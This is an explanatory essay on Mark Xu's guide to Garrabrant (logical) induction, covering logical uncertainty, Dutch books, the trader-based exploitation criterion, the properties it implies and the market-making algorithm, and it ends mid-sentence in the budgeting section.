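# Mark Xu's "An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction"

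## What problem does the guide explain, and what would count as solving it?

"An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction" is an essay by Mark Xu on logical induction, a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can give sensible probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed the theory in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which sets out a test for such probabilities and an algorithm that passes it. Xu wrote his guide for people without much mathematical training and posted it on 3 June 2021 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites on rational belief and AI safety. LessWrong lists the guide as a 24-minute read, while the paper runs to more than 120 pages.

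Xu follows the paper closely enough to put its section numbers in his headings, but he covers only part of it. The paper groups the consequences of its test under twelve headings. Xu explains five of them (convergence, timely learning, statistical patterns, logical relationships and non-dogmatism) and then sketches the algorithm. He leaves out calibration, conditional probabilities, expected values, trust in the consistency of one's own axioms, reasoning about which programs halt, introspection and self-trust. The last two are the biggest omissions, because the paper's abstract lists accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs among its three leading results.

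Xu uses "Garrabrant induction", the term in his title, for the particular algorithm in the paper, by analogy with Solomonoff induction, an older, uncomputable ideal method for predicting observations. Any method that passes the test is a "logical inductor". Usage varies elsewhere. For example, the abstract of a talk at the University of Pennsylvania uses "Garrabrant induction" for the test itself.

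### Missing data and missing computation

Suppose someone is asked what a computer program will print. If they haven't seen the code, they lack information about the world, and Xu calls their uncertainty empirical. If they have read the code and know that it prints the 173,498th digit of pi, the answer follows from what they already know, and they only have to compute it. Their remaining uncertainty is logical. Logical uncertainty also arises in ordinary arithmetic. The number 19,483 is prime, but to establish that by hand, a person has to try dividing it by the 34 primes up to 139.

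People hold graded opinions about such things all the time. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, observes that most people would give each of the ten candidates for the digit of pi at position 10^100 a probability of about one tenth, although nothing about the digit is random. For a very large number N that nobody has tested for divisors, a reasonable first guess at the probability that N is prime is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. These opinions also change without any new observation. *Logical Induction* describes the temptation to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture after Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, and asks how much more confident such a result should make us.

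Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a case where the answer matters. Two programs that can read each other's source code must each decide whether to cooperate. A program that cooperates only when it can prove the other will cooperate is following an all-or-nothing rule. If it meets an unfamiliar program and has found no proof either way, it needs a degree of confidence about what that program will output, even though it can read the code.

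### Why ordinary probability theory has no room for this

Probability theory, the obvious tool to try, fails because of one of its basic rules: if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, then "1+1=2" implies it, since a true statement follows from anything, so a reasoner who obeys the rule must be as sure of B as of 1+1=2. If B is false, the same argument applies to its denial, and B gets probability 0. The reasoner can therefore never give B a probability of one tenth, even if it hasn't computed the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. It is usually called logical omniscience, because a reasoner whose probabilities obey all the rules already knows every consequence of what it believes.

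Xu also supports this conclusion with an example. Alice and Bob each have a box, and the two boxes hold balls of the same colour. Alice dresses to match her ball. Bob goes to the ocean with one friend if his ball is blue, and to the desert with another friend, Dave, if it is red. An ideal Bayesian reasoner, one who updates every hypothesis by Bayes' rule on each piece of evidence, sees Alice in red and immediately raises the probability that Dave is in the desert. A reasoner with limited computing power cannot trace every such chain of inferences. But the example shows only that updating takes a lot of computation, so a reader could conclude that a faster computer would solve the problem. The argument from implication is stronger because it shows that a perfectly coherent reasoner cannot even express doubt about a digit of pi.

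Faster computers would not help in any case. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no program can compute a probability function on the sentences of arithmetic that gives every theorem probability 1 and adds up correctly over sentences that provably exclude each other. Such a function would have to separate theorems from the rest, and no program can do that for arithmetic. The best available is a procedure whose successive guesses approach the right values in the limit, with no indication at any stage of how far off they still are. Mercier and colleagues judge this to be as useless for finite beings as having no definition at all. A solution therefore has to use a program to produce probabilities that are useful at finite stages, not only in the limit.

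Suspending the rule about implication until the reasoner has proved the implication, which is similar to what the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967, doesn't solve the problem. The problem is how to assign probabilities before the proof, and this approach leaves them unconstrained.

### Dutch books, and a weaker test

The argument that a reasoner should obey the rules of probability is about betting. Imagine a share that pays $1 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. A reasoner who gives heads a probability of 1/3 should consider a third of a dollar a fair price, and be equally willing to buy or sell the share at that price. Suppose the reasoner also prices "not heads" at 1/3. A bookie buys one share of each for a total of 2/3 of a dollar. Exactly one of the shares pays out, so the reasoner pays the bookie $1 and loses a third of a dollar overall, however the coin lands. This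 is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the reasoner considers individually fair but that together lose money in every outcome. Xu's version has stakes three times as large and a loss of $1, but he states it in odds and does not say which side the reasoner takes. This matters because a reasoner who bought both shares at these prices would make a sure profit. When the two prices add up to more than $1, the bookie sells both shares instead.

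Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti founded this style of argument in the 1920s and 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dutch Book Arguments*, prices permit such a book if and only if they violate the probability axioms, given suitable restrictions on the bets. The entry also describes doubts about what this implies. A real person can decline to bet, and a sure loss may depend on a logical truth so complicated that no bookie knows it. The second doubt is serious for mathematical sentences. Suppose a reasoner prices "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" at 10 cents, and the bookie has computed the digit. If it is a 7, the bookie buys and gains 90 cents. If not, the bookie sells and keeps the 10 cents. The bookie is certain to profit either way, only because the reasoner has done less arithmetic. To be safe from every Dutch book of this sort, a reasoner must be logically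 omniscient.

Hacking's remedy was to count people as irrational for accepting a bet only if it loses in every world that *they* have not yet ruled out, including worlds that are in fact impossible. The bookie who knows the digit of pi then can't show that the reasoner who doesn't know it is irrational. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops this view with the example of a first-year student who has to decide whether the formula ((p → q) → p) → p is a logical truth. It is, but a student who has just begun the four-row truth table is surely not irrational to be less than certain, and may grow more certain with each row. Hacking's test alone is very lenient, since someone who never reasons never rules anything out. Pettigrew adds a separate account of when ignorance is blameworthy, based on the value of the information that a person could have gathered.

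Garrabrant and his co-authors also count worlds that the reasoner has not yet ruled out, but they extend Hacking's idea by letting the betting go on forever and limiting the bettor's computing power. A reasoner may lose money to someone clever, or to someone lucky for a while, but it may not offer unlimited profit at limited risk to a betting strategy that a computer can work out efficiently.

### Building the criterion

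The first ingredient is a source of proofs, called a deductive process. This is a computable procedure that each day outputs a finite set of sentences, including everything it output before. Xu's standard example, the "Peano Prover", outputs on day *n* all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most *n* characters. He also mentions looser examples, such as the peer-reviewed literature. Xu describes the output as true statements. The formal definition requires only a computable, growing list, but the difference is harmless if the list comes from axioms one trusts.

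Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A market is a computable sequence of daily price lists, in which each price is a fraction between 0 and 1. A price of 75 cents on day *n* means that the reasoner gives the sentence a 75 per cent probability on that day. The reasoner is a market maker, so it must trade with anyone who wants to. Real dealers profit by selling at a higher price than they buy, but the reasoner buys and sells at the same price. The philosophers' worry about people who refuse to bet does not arise, because the reasoner cannot decline a bet and the trades are a way of measuring the quality of its prices.

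The traders are on the other side. Each trader supplies one strategy per day, a set of formulas that turn the price history, including that day's prices, into numbers of shares to buy or sell. One strategy in the paper compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation. If the sentence costs 40 cents and its double negation costs 55, the strategy buys 0.15 of a share of the first and sells 0.15 of a share of the second. The holdings cancel out, and the trader keeps a little over two cents.

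The formulas must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the order, because the construction of the algorithm relies on this. Xu states this condition, but his own example violates it. The strategy in that example buys six shares of whichever is cheaper, "1+2=3" or "2+1=3", so when the two prices cross, the order jumps from six shares of one sentence to six of the other. The double-negation strategy trades in proportion to the price difference, so it avoids this jump.

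A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to write out its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. On day 100 that could mean ten thousand steps, or a million. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are more than 10^30 strings of 100 characters, so an efficient trader cannot match the Peano Prover by brute force and has to rely on patterns. The polynomial limit is used for convenience, and both Xu's guide and *Logical Induction*, the paper it explains, note that a stricter limit would give weaker reasoners that run faster.

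### Which worlds count

"An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction" uses plausible worlds to value a trader's shares while most sentences are still unsettled. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day *n* if its assignments are consistent with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and if it assigns "true" to every sentence the deductive process has output by then.

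That is a much weaker demand than logical consistency. Xu's example uses the sentences EVEN, which states that the 173,498th digit of pi is even, and ODD, which states that it is odd. No allowed world makes both EVEN and "not EVEN" true, because the form of the sentences shows the contradiction. But a world can make both EVEN and ODD true until the deductive process outputs something that rules it out, such as "if EVEN then not ODD". Even the step from "every number has this property" to "5 has this property" still has to be learned. If full consistency were the standard, the valuation of a trader's shares would already contain every consequence of the axioms, which would again assume logical omniscience.

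Xu adds that a bounded reasoner can check whether a world is plausible. Strictly, it can check only a finite part of a world, since a world covers infinitely many sentences, but this doesn't affect his argument. A process like the Peano Prover rules out the impossible worlds one after another, and the worlds it never rules out are exactly those consistent with the axioms.

For example, a trader might buy four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sell three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sell one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. These trades cost a net $2.47. In a world where "1+1=2" and the conjecture are both true, the trader receives $4 for the four shares of "1+1=2" and owes $1 on the conjecture, for a net worth of 53 cents. If "1+1=2" is true but the conjecture is false, the net worth is $1.53. But until the deductive process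 outputs "1+1=2", there is also a plausible world where that sentence is false and the conjecture is true, and the trader's net worth in that world is -$6.47.

### Exploitation

A trader's daily transactions are T₁, T₂, …, and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is the net worth of the first *n* of them in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of these net worths, taken over every day *n* and every world W that is plausible on day *n*, has a lower bound but no upper bound. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) says more plainly that the possible values of the trader's holdings become unboundedly high over time without becoming unboundedly low.

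Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share every day, and the sentence first appears in the deductive process on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and would lose it all in a plausible world where 1+1 is not 2. From day 10, 1+1 is 2 in every plausible world, so the ten shares the trader has bought for $5 are worth $10. By day 100 the trader is $50 ahead, and its profit keeps rising by 50 cents a day. The trader exploits the market because its losses never exceed $4.50 while its profit grows without limit.

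The second example involves sentences that are never settled. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B. The simplest such pair is an undecided sentence and its negation. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process has output "A or B", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the portfolio is worth at least $10. If the trader can repeat the purchase daily at those prices, the guaranteed gain grows by $5 a day.

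Xu relies on a picture in which the reasoner must buy back a share for $1 once the deductive process establishes that the sentence is true. This picture is limited here because the process never establishes A or B. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same picture and call it "illustrative but incomplete". The official definition does not require a payout, because it values the portfolio in every plausible world.

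A second simplification in the guide is less harmless. Xu introduces exploitation as a step from "guaranteed unbounded loss" to "expected unbounded loss". An expected loss is an average weighted by probabilities, but the definition of exploitation contains no probabilities. The reasoner's own prices could not supply them either, because every trade is worth exactly zero at the prices of the day it is made, so the reasoner would never expect to lose anything. Xu later states the definition correctly, in terms of a sequence of plausible worlds, one for each day, in which the trader's winnings grow without limit.

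The slip matters because it hides how demanding the definition is. A Dutch book has to win in every outcome, but a trader can exploit a market without doing so. Its losses must stay limited in every plausible world, while its winnings only need to exceed any given figure in *some* plausible world on some day. So a market also counts as exploitable if it prices a long shot too low, even if the long shot might never come in. Xu's later argument that a good reasoner never becomes certain of an unproved sentence depends on this.

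A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Such a market is called a logical inductor. In Levine's phrasing, no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit.

The criterion for logical induction is a condition on the whole infinite run of prices, and by itself it guarantees nothing about any particular day. On a given day, a logical inductor may well be open to a Dutch book that is easy to find. A trader may even win a million dollars from the inductor, provided that the trader's total winnings stay bounded. Xu's short version, that an efficient algorithm cannot compute a Dutch book against the reasoner, is therefore too strong, and he corrects it a few paragraphs later.

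Whether passing this test solves the problem is a matter of judgement, and "Logical Induction" acknowledges that the field had no agreed standard for a solution. The paper lists seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. Its method was designed to have only two of them, being computable and being safe in practice from Dutch books, and the paper proves that ten more follow. No method could have all seventeen, because a computable reasoner whose beliefs become consistent in the limit cannot also be guaranteed to approach certainty in every universal claim as it goes on to verify all of the claim's instances. The algorithm is also inefficient and cannot direct its thinking at a chosen question, and the paper leaves two further properties undecided. The case for the criterion therefore depends mostly on how much the ten derived properties are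 worth, given that many of them hold only in the limit or with errors that may shrink very slowly.

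## What does a logical inductor learn, and do the guide's arguments show it?

Xu uses the same form of argument for every property he derives from the logical induction criterion. He describes a trader who would exploit any market whose prices lacked the property. A market that this trader exploits is not a logical inductor, so every logical inductor must have the property. For his first example, Xu supposes that every 139th digit of pi is a 7. A trader could buy the sentence stating that the 139th digit is a 7, then the same sentence for the 278th digit, the 417th, and so on. If the prices of these sentences always stayed at least some fixed amount below $1, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the prices must approach $1.

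Such an argument only works if the trader is efficient, its orders are continuous and its losses are bounded. Xu warns that some of his traders are not continuous and says that continuous versions exist. Garrabrant and colleagues also use discontinuous traders in their proof sketches but give continuous ones in their full proofs, so this simplification is harmless. Xu gives less attention to the bound on losses, and most of the gaps in his arguments involve it.

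### Prices settle

The simplest result is that the price of each sentence converges to a limit. If it didn't, then for some price *p* and margin ε, it would fall below *p* − ε infinitely often and rise above *p* + ε infinitely often. If *p* is 50 cents and ε is 10 cents, a trader can buy a share when the price is below 40 cents and sell it when the price is above 60. Each cycle earns at least 20 cents, or 2ε, and the trader can repeat it forever.

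Xu's guide mistakenly has the trader buy at a high point and sell at a low one, which would lose money every time. The argument is sound once "buy" and "sell" are swapped. A reader of the guide asked whether the trader would have to predict the swings. It would not, because its program contains *p* and ε, it receives each day's price, and it can wait as long as necessary for the next swing. Nobody has to discover the right *p* and ε either, because the criterion rules out exploitation by every efficient trader, including the one whose program happens to contain them.

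Two repairs turn the sketch into a proof. To make its orders continuous, the trader starts buying in small amounts just below 45 cents and reaches its full order at 40, and it sells gradually between 55 and 60. This reduces the guaranteed gain per cycle from 20 cents to 10, which is still enough. The trader also needs a limit on its holdings. Without one, it might buy 10 shares in one dip, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after. It would eventually profit from each batch, but the losses it risked before selling would grow without limit in a plausible world where the sentence is false. The trader in the full proof therefore never holds more than one share, a restriction that Xu doesn't mention.

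The limits are also consistent with one another as probabilities. By a 1964 theorem of Haim Gaifman, this requires three things: provable sentences have limit 1, refutable sentences have limit 0, and if A and B provably exclude each other, the limit for "A or B" is the sum of the limits for A and B. Xu argues for the first two but omits the third, which can be argued for with a trader that exploits mismatched prices. If A costs 30 cents, B costs 40 and "A or B" costs only 60, the trader buys "A or B" and sells the other two. Once the deductive process has ruled out A and B both being true, the holdings cancel out in every plausible world, and the trader keeps 10 cents a day.

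Coherence in the limit is a fairly modest result. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that Abram Demski had already published a computable procedure with coherent limits in 2012. A reasoner could also be coherent in the limit and still give 100 per cent to two incompatible claims until it checked them. The case for logical induction therefore depends on how good its probabilities are before the proofs are found.

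### Theorems ahead of their proofs

Suppose a program can quickly write out a list of theorems, one for each day, whose proofs are very long. In Xu's example, the first theorem has a proof of 1 character, the second of 10, the third of 100, and so on. The Peano Prover doesn't output the *n*th theorem until day 10^(*n*−1), yet a logical inductor's price for it on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows. The paper calls this provability induction. Likewise, if the program lists refutable sentences, the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches $0.

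One example in the paper is a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers every input. Running the program proves each case, and the sentences are easy to write down, so the market comes to assign high probability to the pattern on inputs that there has been no time to check. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas. After enough of them turn out to be correct, Hardy begins to trust new ones before he can verify them.

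A market gives a sequence of sentences certain probabilities "in a timely manner" if, for every margin of error, there is some day N after which the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* is within that margin of its assigned probability. Matching sentence *n* to day *n* is an arbitrary choice, as Xu explains. The even-numbered sentences on an easily computed list also form an easily computed list, and so do the odd-numbered ones. The market therefore eventually keeps up with two sentences a day, and by similar reasoning with any polynomial number. Another theorem, which the guide omits, shows that the prices then stay close to the right values on all later days. But the definition puts no limit on how large N may be, so the theorem doesn't show when the prices become accurate. When Xu writes that a logical inductor learns "much faster" than the deductive process, he is comparing the day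 the inductor believes a sentence with the day the process proves it, for sentences late in the list.

Xu's argument for provability induction has a gap. His trader buys theorem *n* on day *n* at a price of at most 1 − ε, and he concludes that it gains ε each time. If the price is always 90 cents and the Peano Prover has output only three of the trader's theorems by day 100, the trader has spent $90, and its net worth is −$87 in a plausible world where all the others are false. By day 1,000, with $900 spent and four theorems proved, the worst case is −$896. These losses can grow without limit, so the trader does not exploit the market, even though every share it owns will eventually be worth $1. Buying every day works if each proof arrives within, say, ten days, as in an example Xu gives earlier. It fails when the delay before each proof keeps growing, which is the case that makes the theorem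 interesting.

The trader in the paper, by contrast, buys one share when the price is below 1 − ε and doesn't buy another until that share is worth $1 in every plausible world. It never has more than $1 at risk, and if the market underprices the theorems infinitely often, the trader profits infinitely often. It can use a small number of steps each day to check whether a share has paid, and it will always find out eventually.

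With the proof lengths in Xu's example, the trader has to wait a very long time between purchases. It buys a share of theorem 1 on day 1 and of theorem 2 on day 2. The second share pays on day 10, so the trader can buy theorem 11 on day 11, but the proof of theorem 11 doesn't appear until day ten billion. By then the trader has earned 30 cents in total. The argument still works, because the definition of exploitation does not depend on how fast profits grow. But the trader's slow profits don't show how slowly a market learns, since a cleverer trader could profit sooner, as the paper notes.

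Garrabrant and colleagues use the same precaution in a more general proof, in an appendix, that no efficient method can keep finding trades that each guarantee a return of at least some fixed fraction of the shares traded. The trader in their proof makes each new investment smaller when more of its earlier ones are unsettled.

### Digits that look random

Many sequences have no pattern that a limited reasoner can use. If each sentence in a sequence states that a more distant digit of pi is 7, a logical inductor's prices for the sentences approach 10 per cent, provided that those digits are hard to predict.

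The digits must be too distant for an efficient trader to compute in time. A program can compute the *n*th digit of pi in time polynomial in *n*, so an efficient trader could work out whether "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" is true and bet on it. The paper's example instead uses positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. The sentences stay short, but computing the digits takes far too long. Each price stays near 10 per cent only while the digit is unknown, and later moves to 0 or 1.

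The theorem needs an exact sense of "looks random". A selection rule gives the *i*th sentence a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. If every weight is 0 or 1, the rule simply picks out an infinite subsequence. Let *t*ᵢ be 1 if the *i*th sentence is provable and 0 if it is refutable. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency *p* if the weighted share of true sentences,

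(*w*₁*t*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*t*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ),

approaches *p* for every selection rule that is efficiently computable and continuous in the market's prices up to and including the current day. For any such sequence, if its sentences are easy to list and all of them are decidable, the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches *p*.

Xu's definition is close to this, but it doesn't mention that the rules may use prices. This matters because a logical inductor may do far more computation than any of the traders, so its prices could contain information that no efficient rule could find without them. Suppose the market charged 2 cents for the sentences about digits that are not 7 and 90 cents for the rest. Buying everything that costs less than 10 cents would lose money, and 10 per cent would be the wrong price for all of the sentences. The theorem covers only sequences in which efficient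 rules can't find a pattern even by using the prices.

Xu's trader buys when the price is more than ε below *p* and sells when it is more than ε above, "making ε profit in expectation". As in his account of exploitation, Xu appeals to expected profit, but the definition of exploitation doesn't involve expectations. Each digit is either a 7 or not, and a trader could in principle buy only losing shares. The full proof rules this out by treating the trader's purchases as a selection rule. The purchases can be computed efficiently from prices and vary continuously with them, so pseudorandomness applies to them, and the fraction that pay must approach *p*. If *p* is 1/10 and the trader buys 1,000 shares at 5 cents each, it spends $50, and about 100 of the shares eventually pay $1 each.

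The proof also has to show that the trader never has more than one share in total awaiting settlement, and that it keeps buying forever, since otherwise its purchases would not count as a selection rule. Xu's sketch covers neither point. Provability induction then follows as a special case, because any selection from a list of theorems is true with frequency 1.

Some sequences have no stable frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one from blocks of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sentences, and so on. The sentences in a block are all true if a certain distant digit of pi is even and all false if it is odd. The overall proportion of true sentences swings up and down forever, but one half is still a sensible probability for any sentence whose digit is unknown. A stronger version of the theorem gives this answer by testing only selection rules that put a limited total weight on sentences within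 any one waiting period.

### Constraints before answers

The program mentioned earlier always outputs 0, 1 or 2, so exactly one of these answers is correct for a given input. A reasoner can give the three answers probabilities that add up to 1 without knowing which is correct. More generally, there may be several easily computed lists of sentences where, for each *n*, the axioms prove that exactly one of the *n*th sentences is true. The sum of these sentences' prices on day *n* then approaches 1 as *n* grows.

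If shares in the three outputs cost 20, 30 and 40 cents, a trader buys one of each for 90 cents and eventually has $1, whichever output is right. If the prices add up to $1.15, it sells one of each and keeps 15 cents. Xu again reverses the directions. His trader buys when the sum is too high and sells when it is too low. His sketch also leaves out that the paper's trader waits to trade again until its shares have the same total value in every plausible world. Until the deductive process has established that exactly one output is right, there may be plausible worlds where none is, and a trader that buys a new set every day could accumulate losses without limit. The wait can end long before anyone knows the program's output.

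Xu illustrates the result with EVEN and ODD, the two sentences about the 173,498th digit of pi, and writes that a logical inductor "quickly learns" to give them probabilities that add up to 1. The theorem does not show this, because it applies to an infinite list of pairs and guarantees sums close to 1 only from some unknown point on the list onwards. For a single pair such as EVEN and ODD, the only guarantee is that the sum approaches 1 in the limit.

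The general version of the theorem covers any linear relationship between truth values that a program can list efficiently. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about 3. If a refutation pushes one price down to zero, the others have to rise. The theorem ensures only that the prices satisfy the constraint, so they may still be highest for the wrong three sentences.

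### Doubt about what the axioms leave open

Some sentences are neither proved nor refuted by the axioms. The paper proves that the limiting price of every such sentence is above 0 and below 1, a property called non-dogmatism.

Suppose the axioms do not refute a sentence, but its price falls towards zero. A trader buys one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. The deductive process never rules out the sentence, so on every day there is a plausible world where it is true. In that world, the trader is ahead by more than $9 after ten purchases and more than $999 after a thousand. The trader therefore exploits the market, although it may never collect anything. If the axioms do not prove a sentence but its price rises towards $1, a matching trader sells shares at 50 cents, 75 cents, 87.5 cents and so on, again risking at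 most $1.

Xu gives the same argument as the paper, and the only correction it needs concerns continuity. Garrabrant and colleagues also give a lower bound on how far the limits must stay from 0 and 1. If κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the sentence (in a technical sense of "program"), the distance is at least *C* · 2^(−κ), where *C* is a fixed positive constant. The guaranteed distance is therefore larger for simple sentences than for complicated ones.

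### Ruined days and guarantees in the limit

Non-dogmatism applies only to limiting prices. The usual rule against dogmatism, Cromwell's rule, forbids probabilities of 0 and 1 for anything except logical truths and falsehoods, because a Bayesian reasoner can never move away from those probabilities. Logical inductors can break this rule, because a market remains a logical inductor after any change to its prices on finitely many days. For example, one could set every price to zero on day 23.

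Xu argues that traders can buy or sell only a finite amount each day, so a finite number of bad days costs the market only a finite amount. This is the right idea, but it omits that later orders may depend on the whole price history, so one ruined day could change every later trade. The proof handles this by giving the trader a copy of the original prices for the altered days. After those days, the trader makes the same trades in both markets, and its net worth in the two differs by at most a fixed amount. So if an efficient trader exploits either market, an efficient trader exploits the other.

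A finite record of prices therefore cannot show whether a market is a logical inductor. A logical inductor could set nonsensical prices for its first million days, and a market that forecasts excellently over the same period might still not be one. All five results are compatible with terrible prices over any period that someone could observe.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any theory able to describe computer programs, no program can calculate how long to wait for a given sentence. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin ε and name a day after which the price would stay above 1 − ε if the sentence were a theorem. Then we could test whether a sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and the other for a margin ε and a day after the named one on which the price is at or below 1 − ε. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search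 succeeds. If it is not, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below 1, so the second search succeeds. The two searches would therefore separate theorems from non-theorems, which no program can do for such a theory.

Commenters disagree about how much this matters. In an Alignment Forum discussion, *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, one argued that it also undermines the results about timely learning, since each guarantees only that a pattern will hold "eventually", in the same sense that the prices eventually converge. Another replied that no method could learn every pattern by a fixed date, because two hypotheses that first differ very late cannot be told apart before then, a limitation that human reasoners share.

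A third contribution to the discussion offered a stronger guarantee, which limits how many mistakes occur but not when they occur. For the paper's algorithm, the factor by which a trader can multiply its money has an upper bound that depends on the trader's initial wealth. The criterion alone does not guarantee this bound, because an algorithm can satisfy it despite bad prices on any finite number of days. Even with the bound, a person looking at a single price on a single day cannot know whether it is a mistake.

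## How is a logical inductor constructed?

The results about learning hold for every market that meets the logical induction criterion, so they would apply to nothing if no such market existed. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists for any deductive process by giving an algorithm that computes its prices. Each day, the algorithm combines many efficient traders into one large trader and then sets prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing. Its three subroutines are called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm. Xu sketches MarketMaker and TradingFirm but covers Budgeter only in a footnote.

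### Setting prices against one trader

MarketMaker takes one trader's strategy for the day, a formula that gives its orders for any prices, and looks for prices at which those orders cannot earn much. Suppose the trader deals in a single sentence and orders 0.8 − *p* shares when the price is *p* dollars, where a negative order is a sale. MarketMaker sets the price at 80 cents, where the trader orders nothing and so cannot gain. If a trader buys at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at $1, the most a share can be worth. If a trader sells at every price, it sets the price at zero. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proved this one-sentence case in *Defensive Forecasting* in 2005, for a forecaster facing a gambler who announces a continuous betting strategy.

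Xu argues that the trader buys at some price and sells at another, so its order must be zero somewhere in between. His argument doesn't cover traders that only buy or only sell, although he mentions purchases at about $1 and sales at about $0 as exceptions.

With several sentences, MarketMaker cannot always find the prices one at a time, because the order for one sentence may depend on the price of another. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore adjust all the prices together. If V(φ) is the current price of sentence φ, and T(V)[φ] is the number of shares of φ that the strategy orders at current prices, the adjusted price is

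max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)[φ])).

The rule raises the price of whatever the trader buys, lowers the price of whatever it sells, and keeps every price between 0 and 1. Adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense, but the adjustment is continuous and always turns a list of valid prices into another such list, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the trader trades no shares of any sentence priced strictly between 0 and 1. It can buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, so it cannot gain in any world.

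Suppose a strategy buys the cheaper of a sentence and its double negation and sells the other. The unchanged lists are then exactly those where the two prices are equal, so the strategy makes the prices agree without affecting how high they are.

Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding the unchanged list, and the exact prices may not be fractions. For example, a trader that orders 0.5 − *p*² shares stops trading at 1/√2, or about 70.71 cents, which is not a fraction. MarketMaker therefore looks for prices at which the trade on day *n* gains at most 2^(−*n*) dollars in any world. At 70 cents, this trader orders a hundredth of a share and could gain at most 0.3 cents. That is within the limit on day 8 (about 0.39 cents) but not on day 9 (about 0.2 cents).

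The subroutine goes through the finite lists of fractional prices, testing each until one passes. Each test is finite. For example, an order for ten sentences has at most 1,024 combinations of true and false to check. The trader's best possible gain varies continuously with the prices and is at most zero on the unchanged list, so some nearby list of fractions must pass, and the search always ends. Over all days, the trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, so it cannot exploit the market.

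### Sentences about their own prices

The search needs strategies to be continuous, although Xu says it works because they are computable. A computer can easily follow the rule "buy one share below 50 cents, otherwise sell one", but a trader using this rule could gain at least 50 cents at any price. For example, it could gain 51 cents at a price of 49 cents, and 50 cents at a price of 50. MarketMaker would therefore search forever from day 2 onwards.

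This rule always profits on some sentences. One can use a standard technique of Kurt Gödel's to write a sentence that means, in effect, "my price today is below 50 cents". The sentence is true if its price is below 50 cents, so buyers profit, and false otherwise, so sellers profit. A trader that followed the abrupt rule on a series of such sentences, one for each day, and waited for each bet to be settled before making the next, would exploit any market, so no market could meet the criterion if it counted such traders.

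A continuous trader has to shift gradually from buying to selling as the price rises. It might buy one share at 49 cents, sell one at 51, and shrink its order in proportion as the price nears 50 from either side. At exactly 50 cents it orders nothing, although selling would have made a profit. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely a trader can see prices.

The theorem on sentences about their own prices covers any rational threshold *p* between 0 and 1. For each day *n*, take a sentence stating that its own price on day *n* is below *p*. The price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* converges to *p*. If *p* is 80 cents, the price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. The price cannot always be slightly below 80 cents, because every sentence would then be true and buyers would keep getting $1 for about 80 cents. It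 cannot always be slightly above either, because every sentence would then be false and sellers would keep about 80 cents each time. The proportion of true sentences so far keeps returning to values near 80 per cent.

Vovk and colleagues found the same behaviour in a well-known forecasting problem that the statistician Philip Dawid had described. In Dawid's sequence, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so every forecast is wrong in a predictable direction. The forecasts made by Vovk and colleagues' method tend to 0.5 on this sequence, and an observer who can measure forecasts only to finite precision cannot detect the error.

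### Keeping traders within a budget

To combine the traders, Xu starts from a list of all those that can lose at most $1. But a program cannot identify these traders from their code, because whether a trader's losses stay limited depends on all its future orders, prices the algorithm has yet to compute, and what the deductive process will output. Xu notes that any trader with limited losses can be scaled down until it risks only $1, but this requires knowing the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues instead accept every efficient trader and reduce its orders when necessary.

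Budgeter does this for a budget of *b* dollars, where *b* is a whole number. In each plausible world W, the trader has *b* + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁) dollars left after its earlier trades, and today's order would lose it −W(Tₙ) dollars. Budgeter multiplies the order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

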